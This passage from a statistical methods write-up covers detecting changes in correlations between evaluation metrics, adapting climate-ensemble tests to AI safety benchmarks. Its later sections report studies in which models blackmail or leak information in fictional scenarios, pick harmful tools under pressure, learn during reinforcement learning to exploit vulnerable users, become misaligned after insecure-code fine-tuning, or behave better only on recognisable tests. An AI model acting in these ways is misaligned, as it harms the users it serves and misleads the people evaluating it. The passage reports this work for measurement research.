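They could reject constancy only for the historical simulations, where the correlation increased, mostly in the last two decades. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not detect this increase. The t-test result implies that the average $z$ rose by about 0.07 from the first half to the second, while the estimate for a single year has a standard deviation of 0.10. A shift of that size widens the overall distribution by only about 6%. $Q$ probably would not have detected it either, because its expected value would have been about 130, below the 141 needed to reject constancy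 with 115 degrees of freedom. The t-test and the Mann-Kendall test detected the change because they use the order of the years.

The result surprised the researchers because the historical simulations had the weakest warming influence, at 2.1 watts per square metre by 2005, compared with 8.3 by the end of the others. The average pressure difference and rainfall also hardly changed in those simulations. A team therefore shouldn't assume that a correlation between metrics is stable just because the scores have levelled off.

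The claim that only the historical correlation changed was dropped before publication. The same five researchers redid the analysis in *The forced response of the El Niño–Southern Oscillation-Indian monsoon teleconnection in ensembles* (Bódai, Drótos and colleagues, 2020). They kept only 63 of the 100 historical simulations, because the ocean in the others still showed artefacts from the start of the simulation. They also covered most of India instead of only the north, added September to the rainfall season, and represented El Niño mainly by sea temperature in one region of the Pacific. They excluded the second climate model because it showed very little correlation.

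When they measured the phenomenon by sea temperature, the relationship strengthened over the long term in every scenario they tested. Using the original pressure difference, they found no change under high emissions alone, but the relationship weakened and then strengthened when carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Two refusal benchmarks could also give different answers about whether a correlation stays constant, so a test result applies only to the pair of metrics the team measured.

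Bódai and colleagues also ran the Mann-Kendall test on every interval within the simulated period to see when the changes happened. The combined historical and high-emissions series covers 210 years and has almost 22,000 pairs of start and end years. The researchers warn that even large clusters of apparently significant intervals may be false detections, because there are so many tests and neighbouring intervals share most of their data. A team could use the interval results to describe a change only after a test of the whole period has established it.

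### A test for changes that reverse

In *Nonlinear forced change and nonergodicity*, Bódai and colleagues devised a test that can catch a correlation that rises and then falls. For each simulation and year, they computed the correlation over time in a 31-year window and transformed it to $z_{\tau,t,n}$, where $\tau$ is the window length, $t$ the year and $n$ the simulation. They compared it with $z_t$, the transformed correlation across the 63 simulations in that year, and added up the squared differences:

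$$v=\sum_t\sum_n\left(z_{\tau,t,n}-z_t\right)^2$$

If the correlation is constant, and correlations over time and across simulations have the same expected value, the differences come only from sampling error, and each squared difference averages about $1/(31-3)+1/(63-3)=0.052$. If the correlation instead peaks in a certain year, a window centred on that year also includes the lower values on either side, so the correlation over time is systematically too low and $v$ increases.

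The exact distribution of $v$ is hard to derive because the windows overlap, so Bódai and colleagues simulated many pairs of variables with a constant linear relationship and normal noise. In 95% of these simulations, $v$ was below about 670. This threshold barely changed when they made successive years dependent or let the slope vary slightly. For the real climate simulations, $v$ was 756, so they rejected the hypothesis.

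The test cannot detect a correlation that changes linearly, because the average over a window then equals the value at the window's midpoint and no systematic difference appears. The Mann-Kendall test detects this kind of change well, and Bódai and colleagues describe the two tests as complementary.

Their test doesn't work for detecting drift in trained models. It is valid only if correlations over time match correlations across runs whenever the relationship is constant, and training runs can violate this condition. In the earlier example of three runs whose scores rose together, the within-run correlation was 1 and the across-run correlation was −0.5 at every step. That gap would make $v$ very large even though neither correlation changed. A large $v$ in a training ensemble therefore shows only that one kind of correlation can't be used in place of the other.

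### Looking for a break in a single run

A developer with only one run can still test whether the line $y=a+bx$ that relates the two scores changes at some checkpoint. If the developer knows where to look, for example because the training data changed there, it can use the Chow test. The developer fits one line to all $T$ checkpoints, then separate lines to those before and after the suspected break. If $E$ is the sum of squared residuals from each fit,

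$$F=\frac{(E_{\text{all}}-E_{\text{before}}-E_{\text{after}})/2}{(E_{\text{before}}+E_{\text{after}})/(T-4)}$$

The numerator measures how much a second slope and offset improve the fit, and the denominator estimates the noise variance. If the line stays constant across 50 checkpoints and the errors are independent and normally distributed, $F$ exceeds 3.2 only 5% of the time. Unlike the tests of correlation, this test can detect a change in offset that leaves the correlation the same.

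If the developer doesn't know where the break might be, it can calculate $F$ for every candidate checkpoint and take the largest value. This again picks the most striking comparison, so the threshold has to be higher. For a long series, with candidates limited to the middle 70% of the run, the threshold rises from about 3.0 to about 5.9.

Another kind of break test targets the correlation itself. It compares $r_j$, the correlation over the first $j$ checkpoints, with $r_T$, the correlation over all of them:

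$$\max_j\;\frac{j}{\sqrt T}\cdot\frac{|r_j-r_T|}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ estimates how much the coefficient varies by chance, and it should allow for dependence between checkpoints. In a long series, the 5% threshold is about 1.36. The test assumes that both scores have constant averages and variances, which learning curves don't have. The developer would therefore have to apply it to changes between checkpoints or to detrended scores, and the result would depend on how well that removed the trend.

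Dependence between checkpoints is also a problem for the Chow test. Suppose half of each departure from the line carries over to the next checkpoint. In a long run, the variance of the average error is then three times what it would be if the checkpoints were independent, and a test for a change in offset at a known checkpoint would wrongly report a break about 26% of the time instead of 5%. The developer can correct for this by estimating the carry-over, but fifty checkpoints give only a rough estimate. Even a real break may be specific to that one run, caused for example by a sudden spike in the training loss. Only repeated runs can show whether the training recipe usually produces it.

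### When the same runs supply every step

The three-step example used 84 runs so that the three estimates would be independent. In practice, a team would train 28 runs and save checkpoints of each at all three steps. Climate researchers can safely reuse runs in a similar way because the chance fluctuations behind the correlation mostly fade within a year. Herein and colleagues checked this and found that their yearly estimates were close to independent.

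Training runs need not forget their starting weights. If the 28 runs happen to show an unusually high correlation at one step, they will probably show it at the next step too. This affects the tests in different ways:

- The two-step comparison and $Q$ become too cautious, because estimates that share their errors differ less by chance than the formulas assume.
- The Mann-Kendall test raises too many false alarms, because errors that persist between neighbouring steps can look like a trend.
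- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can reject constancy because the estimates scatter too *little*.

One remedy is to resample whole runs. The team draws 28 runs at random with replacement, keeps each run's checkpoints together, and recomputes the correlation at every step. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between early and late $z$ gives an interval that allows for the dependence. To get a p-value for $Q$, the team first subtracts the original $z$ at each step from the resampled one. This removes any real drift, so the resampled values of $Q$ vary only by chance. The method is rough when there are only ten runs.

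The team can also use a test for dependent correlations. For two steps $s$ and $t$, it replaces the earlier formula with

$$Z=\frac{(z_s-z_t)\sqrt{N-3}}{\sqrt{2(1-\kappa)}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the correlation between the two estimates' sampling errors. To find $\kappa$, the team needs four more correlations across runs. Let $p_x$ be the correlation between the runs' quick-test scores at the two steps, and $p_y$ the same for the slow test. Let $g$ be the correlation between the quick test at $s$ and the slow test at $t$, and $h$ the correlation between the slow test at $s$ and the quick test at $t$. Then, for normally distributed scores,

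$$\kappa=\frac{p_xp_y+gh+\tfrac12r_sr_t(p_x^2+p_y^2+g^2+h^2)-r_s(p_xg+p_yh)-r_t(p_xh+p_yg)}{(1-r_s^2)(1-r_t^2)}$$

If the two metrics are unrelated both within and between the steps, this reduces to $p_xp_y$.

Suppose one ensemble of 28 runs gives correlations of 0.8 early and 0.4 late, with $p_x=p_y=0.7$ and $g=h=0.5$. Then $\kappa$ is 0.45, $Z$ is 3.22, and the p-value is 0.001, compared with 0.017 for separate ensembles. Following the same runs can give stronger evidence with fewer runs, as long as the team uses a test that allows for the dependence.

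The formulas also assume normally distributed scores. Bódai and colleagues found that departures from normality had a negligible effect on their climate results, but a training ensemble may contain failed runs with extreme scores. If each score's distribution has a kurtosis of 6 instead of the normal 3, the variance of $z$ can double. The two-step comparison would then falsely detect a change about 17% of the time. The Mann-Kendall test doesn't use the expected standard deviation, so it avoids this problem as long as the shape of the distribution stays the same from step to step.

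### How large a change the tests can detect

A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level with two separate ensembles of $N$ runs, the true $z$ values must differ by

$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-3}}$$

The table applies this formula to a correlation that starts at 0.8:

| Runs per step | The correlation must fall below |
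|---|---|
| 10 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.70 |

With ten runs, the size of several public ensembles, the team could reliably detect a change in a strong positive correlation only if it became moderately negative. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would make the quick test far less useful, but the team would probably miss it with twenty runs per step and would miss it about a quarter of the time with fifty.

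Following the same runs through training makes the test more sensitive, but a small ensemble can still reliably detect only large changes. If $\kappa$ is 0.45, ten runs followed this way are about as informative as sixteen runs in each of two separate ensembles, and the correlation would still have to fall from 0.8 to roughly zero for the test to detect the change reliably.

The climate researchers detected a much smaller change, of about 0.07 in $z$. If they had compared only one year from each half of the historical period, their 100 simulations would have given them 80% power to detect a difference of 0.40. Most of their precision came from averaging 58 nearly independent years in each half. A team would not get the same benefit from saving more checkpoints.

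### Showing that a correlation is stable

With ten runs per step, a p-value of 0.6 is compatible with a large change, so a team can't cite it as evidence of stability. It also makes little sense to try to confirm the null hypothesis of perfect constancy, because training almost certainly changes the relationship between two metrics a little. Bódai and colleagues similarly note that a climate under changing external conditions is almost certainly non-stationary, even if a finite ensemble doesn't reveal it. The team needs to know whether the change in the relationship is small enough to ignore.

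Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest change in $z$ it could tolerate, before it looks at the data. The null hypothesis is now that the true change is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and the team tries to reject both possibilities with a one-sided test at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$:

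$$(z_1-z_2)\pm1.645\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-3}}$$

Suppose the team could tolerate a fall from 0.8 to 0.7, which makes $\delta$ equal to 0.23. If both ensembles of 28 runs gave a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from −0.47 to 0.47. The team could rule out a fall below 0.56, but not a fall to 0.6. With ten runs per step and the same correlations, the team could rule out only a fall below 0.22.

If the correlation truly does not change, the team would need about 324 runs per step to have an 80% chance of demonstrating stability within this margin. If the team only cares about the correlation getting weaker, it can drop one of the two tests and would need only about 235 runs. Neither number is feasible for large models. A team with a small ensemble can instead report the largest fall that its data cannot rule out, and decide whether a fall of that size would be acceptable.

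To claim stability over a whole stretch of training, the team has to test each step it measured against a reference step and pass every test. It doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure defeats the claim. But passing all the tests is less likely than passing any single one.

The same method shows that the non-significant results from the climate simulations differ in how large a change they rule out. In the high-emissions simulations, the published p-value and ensemble size imply that the average $z$ differed by less than about 0.05 between the two halves, at the 90% level. For the different climate model, with 35 simulations, the difference could have been as large as 0.10. Even a narrow interval applies only to the comparison used to calculate it. The simulations with steadily rising carbon dioxide also had nearly equal averages in the two halves, yet the published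 study, with fewer simulations and a different rainfall region, found that the relationship had weakened and then recovered.

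## What has been found when models or training change

Few published studies formally test whether a relationship between two metrics has changed. Most report coefficients from at most a few dozen models, and readers have to work out whether the difference between two coefficients is larger than sampling error. Comparisons of older and newer models have found shifts that chance could easily explain. The clearest evidence of change comes from a study of reinforcement learning that compared the same eleven models before and during training.

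### When the set of models changes

Wang and colleagues recomputed several correlations after adding models to their panel. All five below are rank correlations across models, with the number of models in brackets:

| Pair of metrics | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7) | 0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 0.85 (9) | 0.16 (20) |
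| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaking, adjusted for capability | 0.41 (18) | 0.23 (25) |
| Capability and resistance to jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

Capability here means the composite of MMLU and GPQA scores. To measure blackmail and leaking, Wang and colleagues had each model make 100 decisions across fictional scenarios. Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

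The first four correlations moved towards zero. This could happen even if no relationship changed, because researchers tend to follow up the most striking results from a small panel, and chance is most likely to have exaggerated those.

Chance could explain the apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, as the earlier random draws of seven models showed. But the larger panel of eighteen models doesn't establish that the two tests are unrelated, because the Fisher interval around its correlation of 0.02 runs from −0.45 to 0.48. Leaving out one developer at a time gives estimates between −0.22 and 0.39.

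The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to put down to chance. If the first nine models were a random sample of the twenty, the gap between the two $z$ values would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1/6-1/17}=0.33$. (The variances subtract because the nine are part of the twenty.) The actual gap is 1.09, more than three times as large. The first nine may have been an unusual group, or the measurements may have changed. For example, Wang and colleagues first used developers' published MMLU scores and later replaced them with scores from their own tests. Neither explanation involves a change in how specificity relates to knowledge as models improve.

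The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking is the best candidate for a change between generations. A negative value means that more capable models behaved worse. Wang and colleagues added models in two stages:

| Models | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to 0.09 |
| First addition | 6 | 0.54 | −0.48 to 0.94 |
| Second addition | 13 | 0.01 | −0.54 to 0.56 |
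| Both additions | 19 | 0.07 | −0.40 to 0.51 |
| Full panel | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to 0.22 |

The intervals for the original and full panels are the published ones, from resampling models. The other three use Fisher's formula.

The change from −0.44 in the original panel to −0.16 in the full panel understates any difference between old and new models, because the full panel includes the original 21. Comparing the original models with only the 19 new ones gives a larger gap, −0.44 against +0.07, but the formula for two separate groups gives $Z=1.58$ and a p-value of 0.11. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size would require nearly 60 models in each group. Wang and colleagues estimate the change from the original panel to the full one at +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78.

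Before testing the last 13 models, they predicted that the correlation for the full panel would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but its interval still included −0.44, so the data are compatible with no change.

The two panels also differ in other ways, so even a significant difference would not have shown that newer training methods changed the relationship. The number of developers grew from nine to twelve, and the correlation varies between developers. It was positive among Anthropic's five models (0.71) and OpenAI's eight (0.59), but negative for Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral, which have four or five models each. To test whether the mix of developers caused the shift, Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the full panel, matching the mix of developers in the original panel. The median correlation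 was −0.17, so the mix alone doesn't account for the shift. They consider a change between model generations possible but not established.

The correlation for jailbreaks is significant in the later panel (0.34, interval 0.03 to 0.60) but not in the early one (0.08). This difference in significance is not good evidence that the relationship changed, because the interval for the change itself runs from −0.14 to +0.69, which includes zero.

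*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) also compares capability with harmful behaviour across models. In its scenarios, an agent can complete a task with a safe tool or a harmful one, but the safe tool keeps returning errors. The researchers then add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and measure how often the agent chooses the harmful tool. They conclude that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to this tendency. If that relationship stayed weak in later models, it would be stable, but capability would still not be a useful proxy for safe behaviour.

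PropensityBench also gives a reason to keep the test fixed when looking for drift. OpenAI's o4-mini had a propensity score of 15.8% when the harmful tools had names that revealed the danger, and 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the same tools harmless-sounding names. The tools' functions and the warnings about their consequences were the same in both versions. Pressure also raised models' scores at different rates, so a ranking from a low-pressure test may not hold under high pressure. A developer that revised its test between two generations of models could mistake the effect of the revision for a change in the models.

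### When post-training settings change

Public models differ in too many ways for a panel of them to isolate the effect of training. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the training themselves in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. At each size, they tried between 10 and 18 combinations of the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting version.

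They scored every model on four chat tests, marked by a language model, and seven static benchmarks such as GSM8K. Most of these tests measure helpfulness or ability rather than safety, but they show how metric relationships respond to controlled changes. The correlations are across models, with one finished model for each combination of settings:

| Parameters | Combinations | Pairs of chat tests | Pairs of static tests | Validation loss and overall score | Reward accuracy and overall score |
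|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10 | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 18 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8 billion | 15 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The columns for pairs of tests give the average rank correlation within each group. The last two columns compare a training statistic with the average score on all eleven tests, ranking models only against others with the same β. Validation loss is the model's error on preference pairs held back from training. Its sign is reversed here, so a positive correlation means lower loss goes with better scores. Reward accuracy is the share of training pairs on which the model favours the preferred answer.

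Reward accuracy predicted final scores well on the two smallest models but poorly on larger ones, so a developer who had checked it only on the small models would have had good reason to trust it and been wrong about the larger ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, it ranked the learning rates in exactly the same order as the final scores did. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be no more than 1 in 216. At 4 billion parameters and above, it was almost no guide to the final scores, and at 8 billion the correlation was negative. By Fisher's formula, the difference between correlations of 0.95 and −0.40 is roughly four standard errors, although the formula is unreliable for such short lists of ranks.

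The difference between sizes could still be partly due to chance in training. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination once and started all the models of one size from the same checkpoint. Another seed might shift many of those models' scores together, and a calculation that treats the combinations as independent can't account for that.

Validation loss was also a poor proxy for performance on the chat tests. Choosing the model with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62, where 0 means choosing the best available model and 1 means choosing the worst. Among the models with 0.6 billion parameters, the one with the lowest loss performed worst.

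Agreement between the chat tests was more stable. Every pair was positively correlated at every model size. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the combinations with a different set of preference data, the average correlation between chat tests ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 across sizes. At 4 billion parameters, the average was 0.78 with the first dataset and 0.39 with the second. For a single pair of tests, with 18 combinations in the first dataset and nine in the second, this difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The results support the view that the correlation stays positive, but they don't establish that its strength stays constant.

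One language model judged all four tests, which could account for some of the agreement between them. Mahadik and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 or more, so the agreement probably doesn't depend on which model was the judge. The judges could still share a bias, such as a preference for a particular style. At 0.6 billion parameters, their rankings correlated at −0.27, perhaps because the models' answers were too similar to tell apart.

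The study also compared each ranking with the same ranking at other model sizes and steps. On the chat tests, the nine combinations shared by every size ranked similarly at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (correlation 0.70) and among the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. With nine combinations, the Fisher interval is −0.94 to −0.11 for the lowest of these correlations and −0.73 to 0.58 for the highest, so some of the reversals may not be real.

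Rankings were more stable over the steps of training than across model sizes, so a short run of the target model was a better guide than a complete run of a smaller one. After 600 of about 2,030 steps, the ranking on all eleven tests correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the combination that led after 600 steps also finished first. But the best combination at 1.7 billion was the worst of the nine shared combinations at 4 billion.

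But early rankings were not always reliable. With the second dataset, at 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation between the early and final chat rankings was only 0.08 at step 96 and rose to 0.72 by step 144. The rankings also depended on the dataset. At both 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine combinations on either dataset was the worst on the other.

### When reinforcement learning follows safety testing

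A developer may test a model for safety and then continue to train it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined whether scores from before this further training predict how the model behaves during it. They trained eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all from the set Ren and colleagues used in *Safetywashing*, each with three seeds in three simulated environments.

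In each environment, a language model played the user and rewarded answers that the user would like. Half of the users would reward harmful answers:

- Therapy Talk has the model act as a therapist for people with problems such as substance abuse, some of whom want encouragement to continue.
- Action Advice has a general chatbot advise people who are considering something harmful for the first time.
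- Political Question-Answer rewards the model for agreeing with some users' political views.

A second language model rated how harmful each answer was. The main metric, the exploitation gap, is the average harm rating for users who reward harmful answers minus the average for the other users. A large gap means the model has learned to pick out the users it can exploit. For each run, Eshuijs and colleagues took the largest gap over 300 steps.

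They also measured the gap before training. The rank correlations below are across the eleven models. A higher sycophancy score again means less echoing of the user's opinions:

| Environment | Capability and gap, before | Capability and gap, during | Sycophancy score and gap, before | Sycophancy score and gap, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.33 | −0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Action Advice | −0.27 | 0.90 | 0.16 | −0.87 |
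| Political Question-Answer | −0.32 | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.57 |

In Action Advice, the correlation between capability and exploitation went from −0.27 before training to +0.90 during it. The two estimates differ by 3.5 standard errors if their errors are independent. The errors may be correlated because both estimates come from the same models, but even a perfect negative correlation would leave a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. No comparison between older and newer models provides evidence this strong.

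The change is not necessarily a reversal of an established relationship, because none of the correlations in the "before" columns was statistically significant and several models started with a gap of zero. When nearly every score is at its floor, the ranking is mostly noise. Training may have revealed differences that the first measurement could not detect. The two measurements also differ, since one uses a single set of 100 answers per model and the other takes the highest point of a training curve. The eleven models come from only four developers, and five of them are Qwen1.5 models, so the effective sample is smaller than eleven.

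If the team with two safety tests had checked only before reinforcement learning, it would have missed the later pattern, whether the relationship reversed during training or first appeared then.

Most of the seven safety measures that Eshuijs and colleagues tried were poor predictors of the exploitation gap. A useful measure would have a strong negative correlation with the gap, because safer models should exploit less. The average score on three jailbreak tests had correlations with the gap of −0.09, 0.07 and 0.21 in the three environments, none of which shows that it is a good predictor. With eleven models, the Fisher interval around 0.07 runs from −0.55 to 0.64, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

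The sycophancy score was the main exception. In Action Advice, its correlation was −0.87 (Fisher interval −0.97 to −0.57). Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that it worked there because the model has to infer what users want to hear from how they write, which is close to what the benchmark measures. In Therapy Talk, where the user's vulnerability is explicit in the prompt, the correlation was +0.31 and not significant.

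Capability predicted exploitation in Action Advice slightly better than the sycophancy score did. In *Safetywashing*, the correlation between capability and the sycophancy score was −0.67. If it were the same across these eleven models, the partial correlation between the sycophancy score and exploitation, adjusted for capability, would be −0.83, so the benchmark would add a lot of information. If it were −0.90, the partial correlation would be only −0.32. The raw correlation between the sycophancy score and exploitation therefore can't show whether the sycophancy test provides information that a capability score doesn't.

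Models with better scores on Discrim-Eval, the demographic-bias test, tended to exploit users less in one environment and more in another, so the test can mislead as a proxy for exploitation. Its correlation with exploitation was −0.64 in Therapy Talk and +0.65 in Political Question-Answer, both just past the threshold for significance. With 21 combinations of benchmark and environment, about one such result would be expected by chance, so neither coefficient is strong evidence on its own. But their signs match those for model size, which had a correlation with exploitation of −0.84 in Therapy Talk, +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 in Political Question-Answer.

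The differences between environments are too large to be due to chance, at least for model size. Eshuijs and colleagues investigated them by rewriting Action Advice in steps. When they told the model that it was a therapist, the positive correlation between size and exploitation disappeared. The correlation came close to the negative value in Therapy Talk only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Changing the prompt can therefore alter a relationship as much as changing the training method.

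Safety training before the reinforcement learning also affected exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had only been pretrained, on Therapy Talk. Both developed large exploitation gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. The link between greater size and less exploitation in the eleven chat models may therefore not apply to models without similar safety training.

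### An early measurement that stayed informative

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a relationship that changed very little during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf tested whether the first step of training indicates which questions will be affected.

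He used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 75 groups of related prompts. For each prompt, he had a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The margin is the log-probability that the model assigns to the misaligned answer minus the log-probability of the aligned one, so a rising margin means that the model is moving towards misaligned answers. The forecast takes two steps:

1. Before training, calculate how quickly the margin for each group would change if the weights moved in the direction of the first training step.
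2. Fine-tune the model, measure how far each margin has actually moved at six checkpoints, and fit a line that predicts this movement from the initial calculation.

The correlation between predicted and actual movement ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 across the training datasets. With 75 independent groups, a correlation of 0.77 would have a Fisher interval from 0.66 to 0.85. The slope was also nearly constant, at $1.57\times10^{-6}$ after 20 steps and $1.60\times10^{-6}$ after 375, a difference of about 2%.

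These correlations are over groups of prompts within one model, not across models from the same run or from different runs, so they don't show whether a model that scores high on one metric will also score high on another. The similar slopes are also weaker evidence of stability than independent measurements would be. Nadaf found that the pattern had fully formed by step 20. If the margins had mostly finished moving by then, later checkpoints would mostly repeat the earlier result and give almost the same slope.

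The forecast mostly identifies prompts on which the model's preferences move easily, whatever the training data. Nadaf compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. In earlier work, the teaching version had caused much less misalignment. The initial calculations for the two datasets correlated at 0.99 across the groups of prompts, and both kinds of training raised the margin on average.

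The margin also poorly predicted what the models wrote. In 69% of the groups, the initial calculation pointed more strongly towards misalignment for insecure code than for the educational version. But a language model that judged the fine-tuned models' written answers found the opposite order, with misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers after training on insecure code and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A forecast of the margin could therefore be stable and still rank two training datasets wrongly for misaligned behaviour.

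### No ensemble test for safety metrics yet

No one appears to have published an ensemble test of whether the relationship between two safety metrics stays constant. None of the studies above has enough repeated runs for such a test, whereas the climate researchers had dozens of simulations of El Niño and the monsoon.

Wang and colleagues compared different public models, so they had no repeated runs. Mahadik and colleagues had checkpoints and controlled changes to the recipe, but only one seed for each combination of settings. Eshuijs and colleagues trained each model with only three seeds, too few to estimate a correlation across runs. Nadaf's forecast compares groups of prompts, and adding prompts doesn't add training runs.

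Without an ensemble test, claims of stability are as limited as claims of drift. The chat tests in the DPO study agreed at every size, and the slope in Nadaf's study barely changed, but neither study set a maximum tolerable change in advance and ruled out a larger one. No one has yet shown that the across-run correlation between two safety metrics stays within such a limit during training, or measured how far it moves when it doesn't.

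## Finding out why a relationship changed

Suppose the correlation between the team's quick and slow tests was 0.8 for last year's models and is 0.4 for this year's, and a statistical test rules out chance. The right response depends on the cause. More careful testing will restore the old correlation if the scores have become noisier, but not if models have learned to do well on the quick test alone.

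A relationship can change for several reasons at once. The team can check the measurements first, because this requires no training. It can then examine how the models were prepared, whether someone optimised them for the quick test, and whether they recognise the tests.

| Possible cause | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier scores | Weaker correlation, with a flatter line or more scatter | Repeat both tests on the same models |
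| Ceiling or floor | Many models share almost the same extreme score | Add harder or easier questions |
| Less varied models | Weaker correlation, but the same slope and scatter | Compare the fitted lines |
| New prompt or grader | Old models' scores change too | Test old models under the new protocol |
| Unequal preparation | New models lie to one side of the old line | Give every model the same fine-tuning |
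| Memorised label errors | The correlation turns negative among models that fit their training data perfectly | Compare them with models that stopped training earlier |
| Different learning phase | The same change at the same stage of every run | Compare runs at the same stage |
| Optimising for the quick test | The quick score rises while the slow one stalls or falls | Keep a version of the quick test out of training |
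| Recognising tests | Better behaviour only on recognisable tests | Make the tests more realistic |

### Noisy scores

Noise weakens a correlation across models just as it does across runs. A true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.72 if both tests have a reliability of 0.9, and as 0.40 if both have a reliability of 0.5.

The observed correlation between two tests can fall because the models have become more alike, even if the tests are no worse. A test's reliability is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and $\sigma$ is that of the noise. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, reliability is 0.9 when $\tau$ is 3 points but only 0.5 when $\tau$ is 1 point. If $\tau$ shrinks from 3 points to 1 on both tests between last year's models and this year's, the observed correlation drops from 0.72 to 0.40, even if the true scores still correlate at 0.8.

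The fitted line helps show which test is noisy. Noise in the quick test flattens the line, multiplying its slope by that test's reliability. Noise in the slow test adds scatter around the line but doesn't change the expected slope.

To check for noise, the team can repeat both tests, estimate their reliabilities, and divide each year's correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that this correction assumes independent errors and is exact for Pearson's coefficient but only approximate for rank correlations.

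The correction also breaks down when reliability is low. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) applied it to two measures of how difficult a training image is for a model to learn, using 100 classes of about 500 images each and averaging each measure over two training runs. In 70 of the classes, the "corrected" correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a real correlation. The largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, so the correction divided by tiny numbers and produced huge values.

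Li and Ni suggest correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, so that the correction is more likely to be too small than too large. In simulations with 500 units and a reliability of 0.2, this more than halved the mean squared error, from 0.105 to 0.048. With only 20 units, about the size of a typical panel of models, the method made no correction in 94% of simulations. A team with so few models and such noisy tests can't tell from the corrected figures whether the underlying relationship has changed, and needs better measurements to find out.

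Noise shared by two measures can instead raise the correlation between them. When Li and Ni took both difficulty measures from the same training run, the errors in the two measures had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation with two runs, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Something similar could happen if the team started scoring both tests from the same set of model answers, since one unusual batch would affect both scores. The team can avoid this by sampling separate answers for each test.

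### Measuring signal against noise

A model's score also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, and repeated testing of a single checkpoint doesn't reveal this. Heineman and colleagues account for it by measuring a benchmark's signal and noise. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by its average.

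One study tested whether the ratio of signal (the spread of scores) to noise (how much scores fluctuate) indicates which benchmarks give lasting rankings. It used models trained on 25 datasets and counted how often small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this success rate correlated at 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio but had little correlation with signal or noise alone. A benchmark with a wide spread of scores can therefore still be poor at predicting the larger models' rankings if its scores fluctuate just as widely.

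On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ratio was only 1.9 when Heineman and colleagues counted exactly correct answers. Models with 150 million parameters then predicted the larger models' ranking 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, the ratio rose to about 88 and the success rate to 90%. Small and large models had seemed unrelated because of how the answers were scored.

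But changing the score can also change what it measures. In the TriviaQA example, the probability of the correct answer fell during training while the written answers improved. Averaging a score over several late checkpoints reduces noise without changing what it measures, but the benefit may be small. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the probability-based scores this way, the success rate for the average of all 30 tasks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

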